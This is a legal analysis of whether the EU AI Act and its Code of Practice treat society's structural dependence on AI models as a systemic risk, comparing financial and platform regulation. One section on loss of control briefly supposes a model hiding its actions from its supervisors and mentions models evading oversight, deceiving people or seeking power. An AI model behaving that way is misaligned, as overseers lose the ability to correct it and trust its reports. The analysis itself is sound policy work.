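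The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which remains the hardest condition for dependence to meet. Dependence can meet it where people hand over jobs or decisions that they could not have handed to earlier models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, which is easier to show if firms have reorganised their work and dismissed staff. Finally, "said impact" must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The English version of the Act is ambiguous about what must be able to spread, but the word "said" makes clear that it is the impact on the market, as in the German version. The disappearance of products that work without AI is one such impact.

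The appendix then lists six contributing characteristics. These make it more likely that a risk is systemic, but none is necessary, and the appendix requires no minimum number of them.

- **Dependence on capability.** The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier. This fits the transfer of decisions fairly well and shared error badly, since a better model may make fewer mistakes.
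- **Dependence on reach.** The risk grows with the number of users. This fits all four scenarios.
- **High velocity.** The risk can materialise faster than people can respond. Skill loss takes years, so it does not fit, although an outage can turn existing dependence into an emergency within an hour.
- **Compounding or cascading.** The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. This fits well, because a hospital without its old methods passes its patients, and so its problem, to its neighbours.
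- **Difficulty of reversal.** The risk creates lasting changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or that nobody can reverse.
- **Asymmetric impact.** A few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage. This fits an outage but not the slow build-up of reliance, which needs thousands of separate decisions.

The Code's wording on reversal is close to a definition of structural dependence, but a provider could still dispute whether the dependence is hard to reverse in practice. The Norwegian doctors who lost their AI tool ended up no worse than they were before they had it, and a hospital that can retrain its staff in three months has not suffered a lasting change.

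Dependence therefore fits the characteristics of reach, compounding and reversal well, fits capability in part, and fits the other two only when something else goes wrong. A biological attack has nearly the opposite profile, since it can begin with a handful of people and spread within days. Anyone who uses the six characteristics as a checklist will find sudden risks more easily than slow ones. But dependence fits them as well as illegal content or environmental harm does, and both of those are among the examples.

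### Sources of risk and the rule on adoption rates

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, and dependence fits more easily here. The listed capabilities include working autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools and controlling physical systems, all of which let people hand over more work to AI. The listed tendencies include discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability", which cause the harm in the shared-error and outage scenarios.

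The most useful entries describe how people use the model. One is the number of business users and end-users, including end-users who reach the model through another company's product. The Act's own classification criteria are less clear about indirect users. Under the Code, a signatory analysing the source of a risk should consider the people who use the finished products as well as the software companies that hold accounts.

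The list also includes the "vulnerability of the specific environment potentially affected by the model", with the social environment as an example. A hospital that has thrown away its paper forms and dismissed its clerks is a vulnerable environment for a model failure. Dependence is not named here either, but the appendix calls the list non-exhaustive, and the glossary defines a source as any factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". A provider that assesses the risk to critical sectors but not whether hospitals could cope with a failure has left out something the text plainly covers. This is good evidence for the middle reading.

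Two of the chapter's recitals might extend the argument. Recital (i) calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A signatory that refused to consider a serious risk merely because the examples omitted it would be reading the Code against that aim. But under the same recital, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by looking in good faith at the probability and severity of harm and at the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act. So a signatory that consults the Code to learn whether the Act covers dependence must still interpret the Act's own definition.

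Recital (g) is more helpful. It refers to the precautionary principle, under which incomplete scientific evidence is not a reason to ignore a serious risk, and concludes that signatories should extrapolate "current adoption rates" when they identify systemic risks. If 6% of Europe's hospitals let a model allocate their beds in its first year, and the share doubled every year, it would reach 96% four years later. The last hospitals would probably adopt it more slowly, but a provider that considered only the first 6% would be ignoring the recital.

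Adoption rates matter little for a nerve agent, since one user is enough to cause harm. They matter a great deal for risks that grow with ordinary use, so the recital makes most sense if the drafters had at least some of those risks in mind. It still doesn't fully support the broad reading, because a high adoption rate doesn't establish dependence. The Code's periodic review also covers a shorter period. At least once a year, a signatory must check whether its safety framework suits the expected use of its models over the next 12 months. In the example, the first review would consider adoption only up to 12%.

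### Is a model too costly to switch off out of control?

Loss of control is one of the four specified risks, so if it covered dependence, every signatory would have to assess dependence for every model in the class, regardless of what it found in its open search. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Someone could argue that people have lost the ability to shut down a model if doing so would close every hospital in a region.

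The Code's wording gives this argument some support. Such risks "may emerge" from causes such as misalignment, self-replication and power-seeking, so other causes are possible. The wording also concerns practical ability, and a switch that no responsible person would ever use offers little practical control. The paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also classes the slow weakening of society through reliance on AI as accumulative loss of control.

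But the provider of the hospital model can still switch it off, even if doing so would cause serious harm. It can also retrain the model or change its instructions, so it keeps the other two abilities in the definition. The causes that the Code names are all traits or actions of the model, such as deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals or improving itself. Dependence arises from what customers do, and a model with no autonomy could produce it. Both earlier drafts also tied the problem to autonomy, describing it as an inability to control "powerful autonomous" models.

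The argument would also be hard to apply in practice, because signatories must measure each specified risk in tiers that they define by the model's capabilities. This works for loss of control in the usual sense, since testers can measure how well a model evades oversight. But no test of the model alone could measure how much a region's hospitals depend on it.

Dependence should therefore not count as loss of control in itself, but it can make a real loss of control much worse. Suppose a provider discovers that its model has been hiding some of its actions from the people who supervise it. The provider could shut the model down at once, but 300 hospitals that use it to manage their beds need six weeks to restore their old methods. If the provider waits for them, an unreliable model stays in charge of those beds in the meantime. A provider that leaves this delay out of its loss-of-control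 scenarios will underestimate the danger.

Dependence also weakens one of the Code's remedies. If a systemic risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to take appropriate steps, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Those steps are practical only if customers can manage without the model. A signatory that intends to take them has a reason to check whether customers can, even if it rejects the broad reading of "society as a whole".

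### What follows for a risk outside the four

A provider must treat a risk it identifies through the open search almost the same way as a specified one. It must write scenarios for the risk and then, under Commitment 3, gather information that doesn't depend on the particular model, evaluate the model, work out how the risk could lead to harm, estimate probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. Providers can use methods such as expert interviews, surveys and community consultations, which would reveal more about dependence than a benchmark could.

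The estimate need not be precise. A provider might put the chance of a serious regional outage at 5–10% a year and the damage at €200–500 million, which gives an expected annual loss of €10–50 million. The Code also allows words such as "moderate" or "critical", which the provider could use for the transfer of decisions, where a figure in euros makes little sense.

The main difference is in Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it could treat dependence as acceptable if at least nine in ten of its hospital customers can run their emergency departments for three days without the model, and check this with a survey and an occasional drill.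 If the figure fell below nine in ten, the provider would have to act before it could continue offering the model, perhaps by helping hospitals prepare a fallback.

These duties are demanding, though recital (c) allows the amount of work to vary with the size of the risk. But they apply only to a risk that the provider has identified as systemic. A provider that adopts the narrow reading can put dependence on its first list, conclude without needing prior approval that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and assess it no further.

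The provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes how it searched for risks of all five types, including risks to "society as a whole", and what it assumed about how people would use the model. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its duties under the Act, and the AI Office could still find that the search was inadequate.

### Reliance in the drafts

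The Code went through three drafts, and the drafters came closer to naming dependence in the second than in the final text.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Wording closest to dependence |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | "Human agency, or society as a whole", among the effects that signatories may consider |
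| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | "System-wide reliance on a small number of models" and "human agency", which signatories must consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | "Society as a whole", on an optional list |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four, plus any others found through the open search | "Society as a whole" as a type of risk, "concentration of power" as an example |

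The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also described risks more neutrally. A risk could materialise suddenly or gradually, openly or invisibly, and through feedback loops, and it might have no clear actor behind it. That description would fit a decade of declining skill among radiologists very well. In the second draft, the chairs replaced these descriptions with reasons for calling a risk systemic, including speed. Gradual risks could still qualify, but their slowness now counted slightly against them.

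The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was the only version to mention reliance. Under infrastructure and system reliability, it listed the danger that one failure could bring down much else because of "system-wide reliance" on a few models. This describes the outage scenario and, read a little loosely, shared error. The phrase fits the middle reading because it treats reliance as the reason one failure does so much damage. "Human agency", which appeared alongside public health and democratic processes in a list of things that could suffer large-scale negative effects, is closer to the broad reading. A society whose officials only approve what a model proposes has arguably lost some agency, even if nothing has failed.

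The optional list in the third draft, reproduced in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), included neither phrase. Its examples under "society as a whole" were the environment, non-human welfare, the stability of the financial system, democratic processes and harmful content. The obligation had also become weaker. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories committed to "selecting" risks significant enough to deserve further assessment, whereas in the final version they commit to identifying them. The final version made the search for risks compulsory and added concentration of power and public mental health, but it did not restore reliance or agency.

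The deletion shows that the drafters didn't consider reliance important enough to name. A defender of the narrow reading can say that they thought of reliance and rejected it, but the deletion hardly shows that they thought the Act excluded it. In their opening statement to the third draft, the chairs describe their work mainly as streamlining, clarifying and adding essential details, and mention neither phrase. The examples have never been exhaustive. The drafters were also independent experts writing a voluntary code, so their deletions carry much less weight than a legislator's.

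In a note in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk is "a fundamental notion" which must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. It suggested that the lists of risks might therefore belong in its own guidelines. This gave the experts a reason to leave the meaning to the Commission, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 did not settle it.

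### The dispute over the lists

The earliest criticism, and the most relevant to dependence, came from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Its *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024) argued that the first draft almost entirely missed the most likely route to systemic harm. General-purpose AI was becoming "universal digital infrastructure", it argued, and companies with no bad intentions could cause harm by deploying it too early or in the wrong places. It compared this danger to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from one security company crashed computers around the world. It also gave the example of a system that summarises people's histories to assign unemployment benefits.

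The second draft, with its phrase about reliance on a few models, appeared a week after this article. Hugging Face had submitted its comments to the drafters and may have influenced the wording, but other participants may have raised the same point. The criticism concerns failures that spread because many organisations share the same technology. It doesn't cover a society that loses the ability to work without AI while the AI works well.

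Hugging Face was less successful with its objections to the four hazards. In March 2025, it said that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure and proposed moving the other three to the optional list. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, a view that the spread of autonomous agents has since made harder to defend. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since many smaller developers who share models on its platform would struggle to pay for such assessments.

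Civil society groups mostly wanted a longer compulsory list. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over existing harms to fundamental rights. Objections became much sharper after the third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025), signed by a group of organisations, warned that the Code would be unfit as a model for later standards if it included fundamental rights only for information.

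The most important complaint came from politicians who had negotiated the Act. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the Commission's vice-president that the Code's drafters had confused which models count as having systemic risk with which risks providers must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether it is classified as having systemic risk. Once it is, they argued, the provider must assess risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole", with no further test of severity or significance.

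The negotiators were right that a voluntary code can't make a category in the Act optional, and the final version includes all five types in the compulsory search. But they went too far in treating capabilities as relevant only to classification. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the definition of the risk itself, so a provider has to apply them when it decides what to assess. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues face the same difficulty when they argue that a systemic risk can result simply from the large-scale adoption of AI models. Their reading would cover most forms of dependence, but it would give those words very little effect. Courts also give little weight to letters written after a law's adoption as evidence of what the legislators meant. The negotiators mention dependence in their letter only when they remark that the consequences could be especially disruptive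 as businesses and people use AI more widely, which treats reliance as something that makes the consequences worse.

The drafters and their supporters gave several reasons for the shorter compulsory list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports that the draft described the optional risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) also reports the arguments that compliance should be as easy as possible and that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models.

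The appeal to other laws is weak in the case of dependence. Data protection law helps people whose data a company misuses, but no authority is responsible for the combined effect of thousands of lawful decisions to rely on AI. The argument about finished products is stronger, because a hospital's dependence comes from its own software, staffing and training, most of which the model's provider never sees. The final version omits a sensible answer from the second draft, that in some cases a provider might be able to assess a risk even if it could not mitigate it.

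The chairs' most important reason is that the definition's "core component" is that the risk is specific to capabilities at the frontier, as they and the vice-chairs write in a statement accompanying the final text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also asked the Commission to declare, in its enforcement priorities, that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

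A provider could cite this statement against the broad reading, and it would be right that the Code's drafters did not intend "Risks to society as a whole" to cover every social effect of AI. But they kept the category and required signatories to search for such risks. If the Commission granted their request, a signatory could ignore a town hall's reliance on AI for routine letters, which older models write just as well, but it would still have to consider what happens when a ministry lets AI make decisions that no earlier model could have made.

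## Can duties on single providers reach a risk they create together?

A hospital or ministry that relies on AI can usually choose among several models. But Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes duties on each provider separately, and the Code of Practice covers the risks "stemming from the model" each signatory offers. So even if the definition of systemic risk covers dependence, each provider may be able to say truthfully that its own model makes almost no difference to it.

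Other countries' laws raise the same problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) names the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan as the places that have legislated on systemic risk assessment in any depth, and finds that all four place the duty mainly on the provider. South Korea's law covers a somewhat wider group, since its "AI business operators" include companies that deploy models as well as developers.

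### Five models and a thousand hospitals

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI to order tests and allocate beds, and that none could stop using it without intolerable disruption or expense. They use five models, each from a different provider, with 200 hospitals on each. Each provider could serve up to 250 hospitals. If one left the market after reasonable notice, its 200 hospitals could move to the other four, 50 to each.

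The first provider wants to know how much its model adds to this dependence. With the model on the market, 1,000 hospitals can't work without AI, and the same number still couldn't if the provider withdrew it. The difference is zero, and the other four providers would get the same answer, so the five contributions add up to zero even though every hospital is dependent.

This test of marginal contribution removes one cause and leaves everything else in place. It works well if only one model can give a certain kind of dangerous help, but it fails when the causes can replace one another. For example, two people might separately set fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire would have been enough. Neither person made the difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody burned down the house.

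Under a test of contribution to a joint cause, a model counts instead if it is a necessary part of some group of causes that is sufficient for the result. Each model can serve 250 hospitals, so any four of the five can serve all 1,000, but any three can serve only 750. Each model is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient group of four, and each provider counts as a contributor. Because the providers are alike, it is natural to divide the total equally, at 200 hospitals each, and these shares do add up to 1,000.

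EU competition law already has a test for one company's contribution to a combined effect. In *Delimitis* (1991), the Court of Justice considered a brewery's contract requiring a pub to buy its beer from that brewery. One such contract hardly affects the market, but thousands can close it to new brewers. The Court asked whether all such contracts in the market together had that effect, and then whether the brewery's own contracts contributed significantly to it. By analogy, the AI Office could ask whether Europe's hospitals can still work without AI, and then whether a particular model contributes significantly to their dependence. Among 1,000 hospitals, a provider supplying 200 would meet the second part of the test, and one supplying five probably would not. The AI Act doesn't set out these two steps, so the comparison shows only that such a test is workable in EU law.

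Providers could object that this makes them answer for their competitors' sales. That is a good objection to requiring each provider to end the whole problem, but a much weaker one to requiring each provider to assess the whole problem and mitigate its own share. The first provider could help its 200 hospitals prepare to work without AI, and the other providers would be responsible for the remaining 800.

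The middle reading counts dependence only as a source or amplifier of another harm. In an outage, it mostly avoids the difficulty, because the marginal test gives a sensible answer. If a model fails without warning and switching to another takes six weeks, the 200 hospitals that use it are all affected at once, however much spare capacity competitors have.

The difficulty returns in the shared-error scenario. Suppose the woman who cared for a parent applies to forty employers, eight using each of five models, and all five models underrate applicants with gaps in their work history. Withdrawing one model would not help her, because its eight employers would move to another with the same flaw. Hacker and colleagues use the term "multi-model risk" for cases where several models fail in connected ways, for example because they learned from similar data. They object that defining systemic risk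 by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on finance, which focuses on how institutions interact.

That criticism applies more to how providers carry out assessments than to the Act's wording. The definition refers to the capabilities of "general-purpose AI models", in the plural, so an assessor could compare today's leading models as a group with older ones. The category of multi-model risk also concerns failures, whereas the 1,000 hospitals are dependent even when all five models work perfectly.

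A provider might add that five competing companies do not form a system. The EU's General Court rejected a similar argument from Amazon about online marketplaces under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, explains that the Court found that marketplaces can create systemic risks under that law even though they are independent of one another. The judgment only partly answers the provider's objection, because Amazon was large enough to fall under the law by itself and the Court did not need to add its effects to those of other companies.

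### The safe reference model rule

A rule in Appendix 2 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, has a similar gap. It lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier "safe reference model" for a particular risk. The signatory must still assess the new model, but it no longer has to have independent experts evaluate it for that risk before release or give such experts free access afterwards. It can also leave its summary of the Model Report unpublished. If the status covers every systemic risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can skip its six-monthly updates to the AI Office.

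The reference model must either have passed a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The signatory must know enough about it and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then satisfy three conditions:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
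- no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests that the risk has materially increased.

This makes sense for chemical weapons, since a model that knows no more chemistry than its predecessor is unlikely to be more dangerous. But dependence can grow while benchmark scores stay the same. For example, a provider could release a cheaper model each year with unchanged scores, while the number of hospitals that can't work without its models rises from 20 to 60, then 180, then 540.

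The third condition should prevent the provider from using the rule here, because a threefold rise in dependent hospitals is a reasonable ground for thinking the risk has increased. The condition works less well when dependence grows in small steps. A provider could call each 10% increase immaterial and use each model as the reference for the next. After eight such increases, dependence would have more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14).

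The rule can miss growth in total use. Suppose one provider serves 200 hospitals and has no competitors. During an outage, those hospitals can send patients to 800 neighbours that still work by hand. Over the next three years, four competitors sign up the 800. The first provider then releases a new model with the same scores and the same 200 customers, but far fewer hospitals could now take those customers' patients if AI services failed together. A provider that looks only at what its own model adds may conclude that the risk has not increased, but it has to take the other 800 hospitals into account if it treats its model as part of a joint cause.

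Dependence could go unnoticed from the start if the reference model is old. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, so its provider may never have checked whether anyone could manage without it. The AI Office could close much of this gap by announcing that it considers a large market-wide rise in reliance a reasonable ground for denying the status.

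### Carey's argument about models and systems

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, traces the problem to the distinction between models and systems. A model can't do anything until someone builds it into a system, such as a chatbot or a hospital's record software. So the model creates the potential for systemic risk, but the harm arises in systems. Yet the Act puts the duties on systemic risk on the model's provider. A company that builds a system on the model has few duties beyond transparency, unless the Act classes the system as high-risk.

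For example, a program that writes discharge letters is unlikely to count as high-risk, but hospitals that have dismissed their clerks may be unable to discharge patients without it. The company that sells the program knows which hospitals have reorganised around it, but only the provider of the underlying model must assess systemic risk, and that provider may not know that the program exists. Carey calls this a regulatory "blind spot" and warns that companies could exploit it by building powerful models into systems that the Act treats as low-risk.

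Carey goes too far in suggesting that any system built on such a model necessarily carries its systemic risk. A town hall's letter-writing tool does not pose a biological risk just because its underlying model can answer some virology questions. But the argument is persuasive for dependence, because people mostly depend on finished products.

The 2026 amendments help a little, because the AI Office can now examine a model and a product together if one company makes both. National authorities remain responsible for areas such as the judiciary, border management and financial institutions, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. But hospitals often buy their software from companies other than the model's maker, and centralising enforcement does not in itself require those companies to assess dependence.

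Carey's other main complaint is that the Act lets private companies decide what counts as systemic risk. Model developers have most of the technical expertise, so they can narrow the term to risks they know how to measure. Carey's example is the optional list in the Code's third draft. The final version replaced that list with a compulsory search for risks, but each provider still makes the first judgement about whether dependence is systemic. None of the five providers has much reason to be the first to call it systemic, because that provider would take on costs that its competitors avoid.

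The obvious remedy is to give duties to the companies that build and use the systems. Carey warns that this could overburden small firms and spread the work of managing risk among too many of them. It would also worsen the attribution problem for dependence. There would be a thousand negligible contributions instead of five, because each of the 1,000 hospitals could say that its own decision to dismiss its clerks hardly affects whether Europe can manage without AI.

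### What providers can find out

Article 55 is broader than Carey's argument suggests, because it also covers risks "at Union level" that stem from the "use" of models. A hospital's decision to reorganise around a model is part of how it uses the model. Article 56 requires the AI Office to aim for codes of practice that consider how risks "emerge and materialise along the AI value chain", so the legislators evidently knew that much of the harm would arise in other companies' products.

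A lawyer could also make a small argument from grammar that providers must look beyond their own products. Article 55's duties on testing and cybersecurity concern "the model", but its duty to assess and mitigate concerns risks from "models". The plural may simply match "providers" at the start of the sentence, however, so it can't settle much by itself. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

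The Code gives better support, because signatories must gather "model-independent information", which can come from surveys, market analyses and forecasts of general trends. Any of the five providers could learn from a survey that all 1,000 hospitals have given up their old methods. The Code also defines sources of risk to include factors that matter only in combination, which is close to the idea of a joint cause.

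After release, signatories must monitor the model's effects, for example by talking to the people affected or analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. They must update the Model Report if a material change in how people use the model, or in the products that contain it, seriously undermines their reasons for calling the risks acceptable. So a provider can't rely forever on an assessment it made when 20 hospitals used its model.

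But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that providers "typically lack visibility into context-specific harms arising during deployment". The Code allows for this limit, since it calls for records of how a model fits into other products only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them. Usage records may show that a hospital sends 3,000 requests a day, but not whether it still employs anyone who could do the work by hand.

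No provider can easily calculate the total from its own records either. The Code encourages signatories to share information about risks, and it lets them use estimates "produced with other providers" when they forecast future capabilities. But competitors that exchange detailed customer figures could breach competition law. The AI Office is better placed to calculate the total, because it receives every signatory's Model Report. It could also publish a combined estimate, which signatories would then have to consider. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, may also issue opinions on the uptake of AI, on digital skills, and on accountability along the value chain.

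Duties on single providers can therefore reach a shared risk at the assessment stage, if the AI Office asks each provider about its contribution to the joint cause and supplies the total across providers. Mitigation is harder, because each provider can act only on its own model and customers.

### What a provider could do about dependence

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering a model's outputs, training it to refuse some requests and releasing it in stages. None of the examples mentions continuity or the ability to switch models. But the list is not exhaustive, and one item, "offering tools for other actors to use", could cover much of what hospitals need. Five kinds of measure seem practical, and they help in different scenarios.

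| Measure | Outage | Shared error | Skill loss | Transfer of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity plans | Keep essential work going | No help | Help if staff practise the plan | Help if officials can take over |
| Notice before retirement | Helps only with planned withdrawals | No help | Gives time to retrain | Gives time to rebuild expertise |
| Portability | Helps if another model is working | Helps if the other model makes different errors | No help | No help |
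| Usage reporting | Shows how many customers a failure would affect | Shows how many employers share a model | Shows which tasks people have handed over | Shows which decisions may have moved |
| Design that keeps users practised | Helps staff take over | Helps recruiters notice errors | Helps most directly | Helps if reviewers have enough time |

Providers already take some steps to keep their models available. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers even if OpenAI's service fails. Since November 2025, customers have been able to use Anthropic's Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Having more than one way to reach the same model helps if one company's service fails, but not if the model itself has a fault. After the simultaneous failures of September 2026, a hospital would be wise to have at least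 one fallback that does not rely on the internet.

Providers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying users within days after complaints. It gave about two weeks' notice before retiring the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. A hospital that needs six weeks to restore its old methods could manage with 60 days' notice, but not with two weeks'.

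Shared technical standards have improved portability. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, is an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation that December. A hospital that has connected its records through such a standard has less to rebuild when it changes models, though it must still test whether the new model does the work safely. Portability also makes dependence harder to attribute to any one provider, because the more easily hospitals can switch, the more truthfully each provider can say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing.

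The AI Office could learn more from usage reports. Anthropic has published an Economic Index since February 2025, based on a privacy-preserving analysis of conversations with Claude. The September 2025 edition found that the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. OpenAI's 2026 figures on business use are another example. If all five providers reported such figures by sector and in the same format, the AI Office could see where delegation was growing fastest. It would still need surveys to learn whether people could go back to doing the work themselves.

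Design that keeps users practised is the least developed measure. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google introduced learning modes, which guide students towards an answer with questions and hints. A radiology program could similarly ask trainees to record their own reading of a scan before it showed the model's. The extra step would take time, so hospitals under pressure would be tempted to turn it off, and a provider that made it compulsory might lose them to a competitor.

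Occasional practice may not be enough either. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still worked without the tool on some days. The cause is uncertain, but a provider that recommends one AI-free day a week should check whether the advice works, for example by comparing unaided performance at hospitals that do and don't follow it.

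## Do other uses of "systemic risk" cover dependence more clearly?

Financial regulators, who have long dealt with risks that many firms create together, were using the term "systemic risk" decades before the AI Act. EU laws on banks' technology and on online platforms have since adopted the idea, and the International AI Safety Report uses it too. Some of these uses cover reliance more clearly than Article 3(65) does, and both sides in the dispute over dependence can base arguments on that difference.

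### Finance

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, while other supervisors watch individual banks and insurers. The law that created the board, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the working of the internal market. Since a 2019 amendment, the harm to the real economy can be confined to one member state.

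The definition does not mention reliance, but reliance explains how a failure spreads. Suppose a bank with €6 billion of capital has lent €10 billion to another bank, which fails and repays only 30%. The first bank loses €7 billion, which is more than its capital, so it fails too, and the banks that lent to it are in danger. A recital in the European Union's regulation gives three main criteria for judging how much an institution matters to the system: its size, its links with other institutions, and its "substitutability", meaning how far others could provide the same services if it failed.

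Substitutability comes close to structural dependence, but in finance the harm is disruption. The economy can't do without banks, but nobody calls that dependence a systemic risk as long as payments go through. The middle reading treats AI the same way, so skill loss or the transfer of decisions would count as a systemic risk only if it made a disruption more likely or more damaging.

However, the legislators wanted supervisors to act before a crash. In the first recital, they blame the old system for failing to "prevent the accumulation of excessive risks". So a slow build-up can justify early action even if it is not yet a harm. The regulation also makes a public body, the board, responsible for identifying the risks that banks create together and issuing warnings and recommendations. Those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. Under the AI Act, each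 provider makes the first assessment separately.

### Technology suppliers to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms working when their technology fails. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate outside suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The criteria for designation in *Article 31, Designation Of Critical ICT Third-Party Service Providers* explicitly include "the reliance of financial entities" on a supplier for critical or important functions, whether direct or through subcontractors, and the supplier's "degree of substitutability".

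The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into numbers. To reach the second, qualitative stage of the assessment, a supplier must pass three tests:

- It supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in at least one category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
- Its customers include a minimum number of institutions that regulators already class as systemically important.
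- For at least 10% of the firms in a category, either no other supplier has the capacity to provide the same service, or moving the service to another supplier would be "highly difficult".

These tests mostly measure dependence on one supplier. Suppose 1,000 banks of equal size use AI to check payments for fraud, with 200 banks on each of five providers' models, and none could still do the checks by hand. Each provider has a 20% share, twice what the first test requires. But if every bank could easily move to another model, the figure for the third test would be zero. None of the five providers would be critical, although all 1,000 banks would be structurally dependent on AI.

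The word "reintegrate" in the delegated regulation might change that result. The formula for the third test counts firms that would find it highly difficult to "migrate or reintegrate" a service, and reintegrating a service normally means taking it back in-house. If that is what it means here, each provider's figure rises from zero to 20%. But the formula then refers to another provider, and the criterion it belongs to mentions only migration, so the word is a weak basis for bringing structural dependence into DORA. Article 28 of DORA deals with such dependence more directly. It requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical functions, either by switching or by taking the work back. That duty falls on the firm itself, which knows whether it still employs anyone who could do the work.

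ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the supervisors first designated critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025, using registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. The AI Office has no comparable register of which hospitals or ministries use which models, and for what. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the 19 designated suppliers. All three belong to groups that also develop AI models, but Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts the 19 into cloud, data centre, network and financial technology companies, with no category for AI developers.

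Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct oversight because finance increasingly depends on them (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026; PYMNTS, *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight*, 2026). The supervisors have some reason to worry about suppliers in general. Their first annual report on incidents under DORA traced a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). But that figure doesn't show how many firms could have carried on without the supplier.

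DORA would cover an outage at a bank's AI supplier well. It might also cover shared error, since the European Commission's criteria include the effect of a supplier's failure on the "quality" of financial services. DORA covers skill loss only where the loss makes a supplier harder to leave, and it barely covers the transfer of decisions.

### Chatbots and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. The law never defines the term. Instead it lists four groups of risks, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, summarises as follows:

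- illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, to minors, and to physical and mental well-being.

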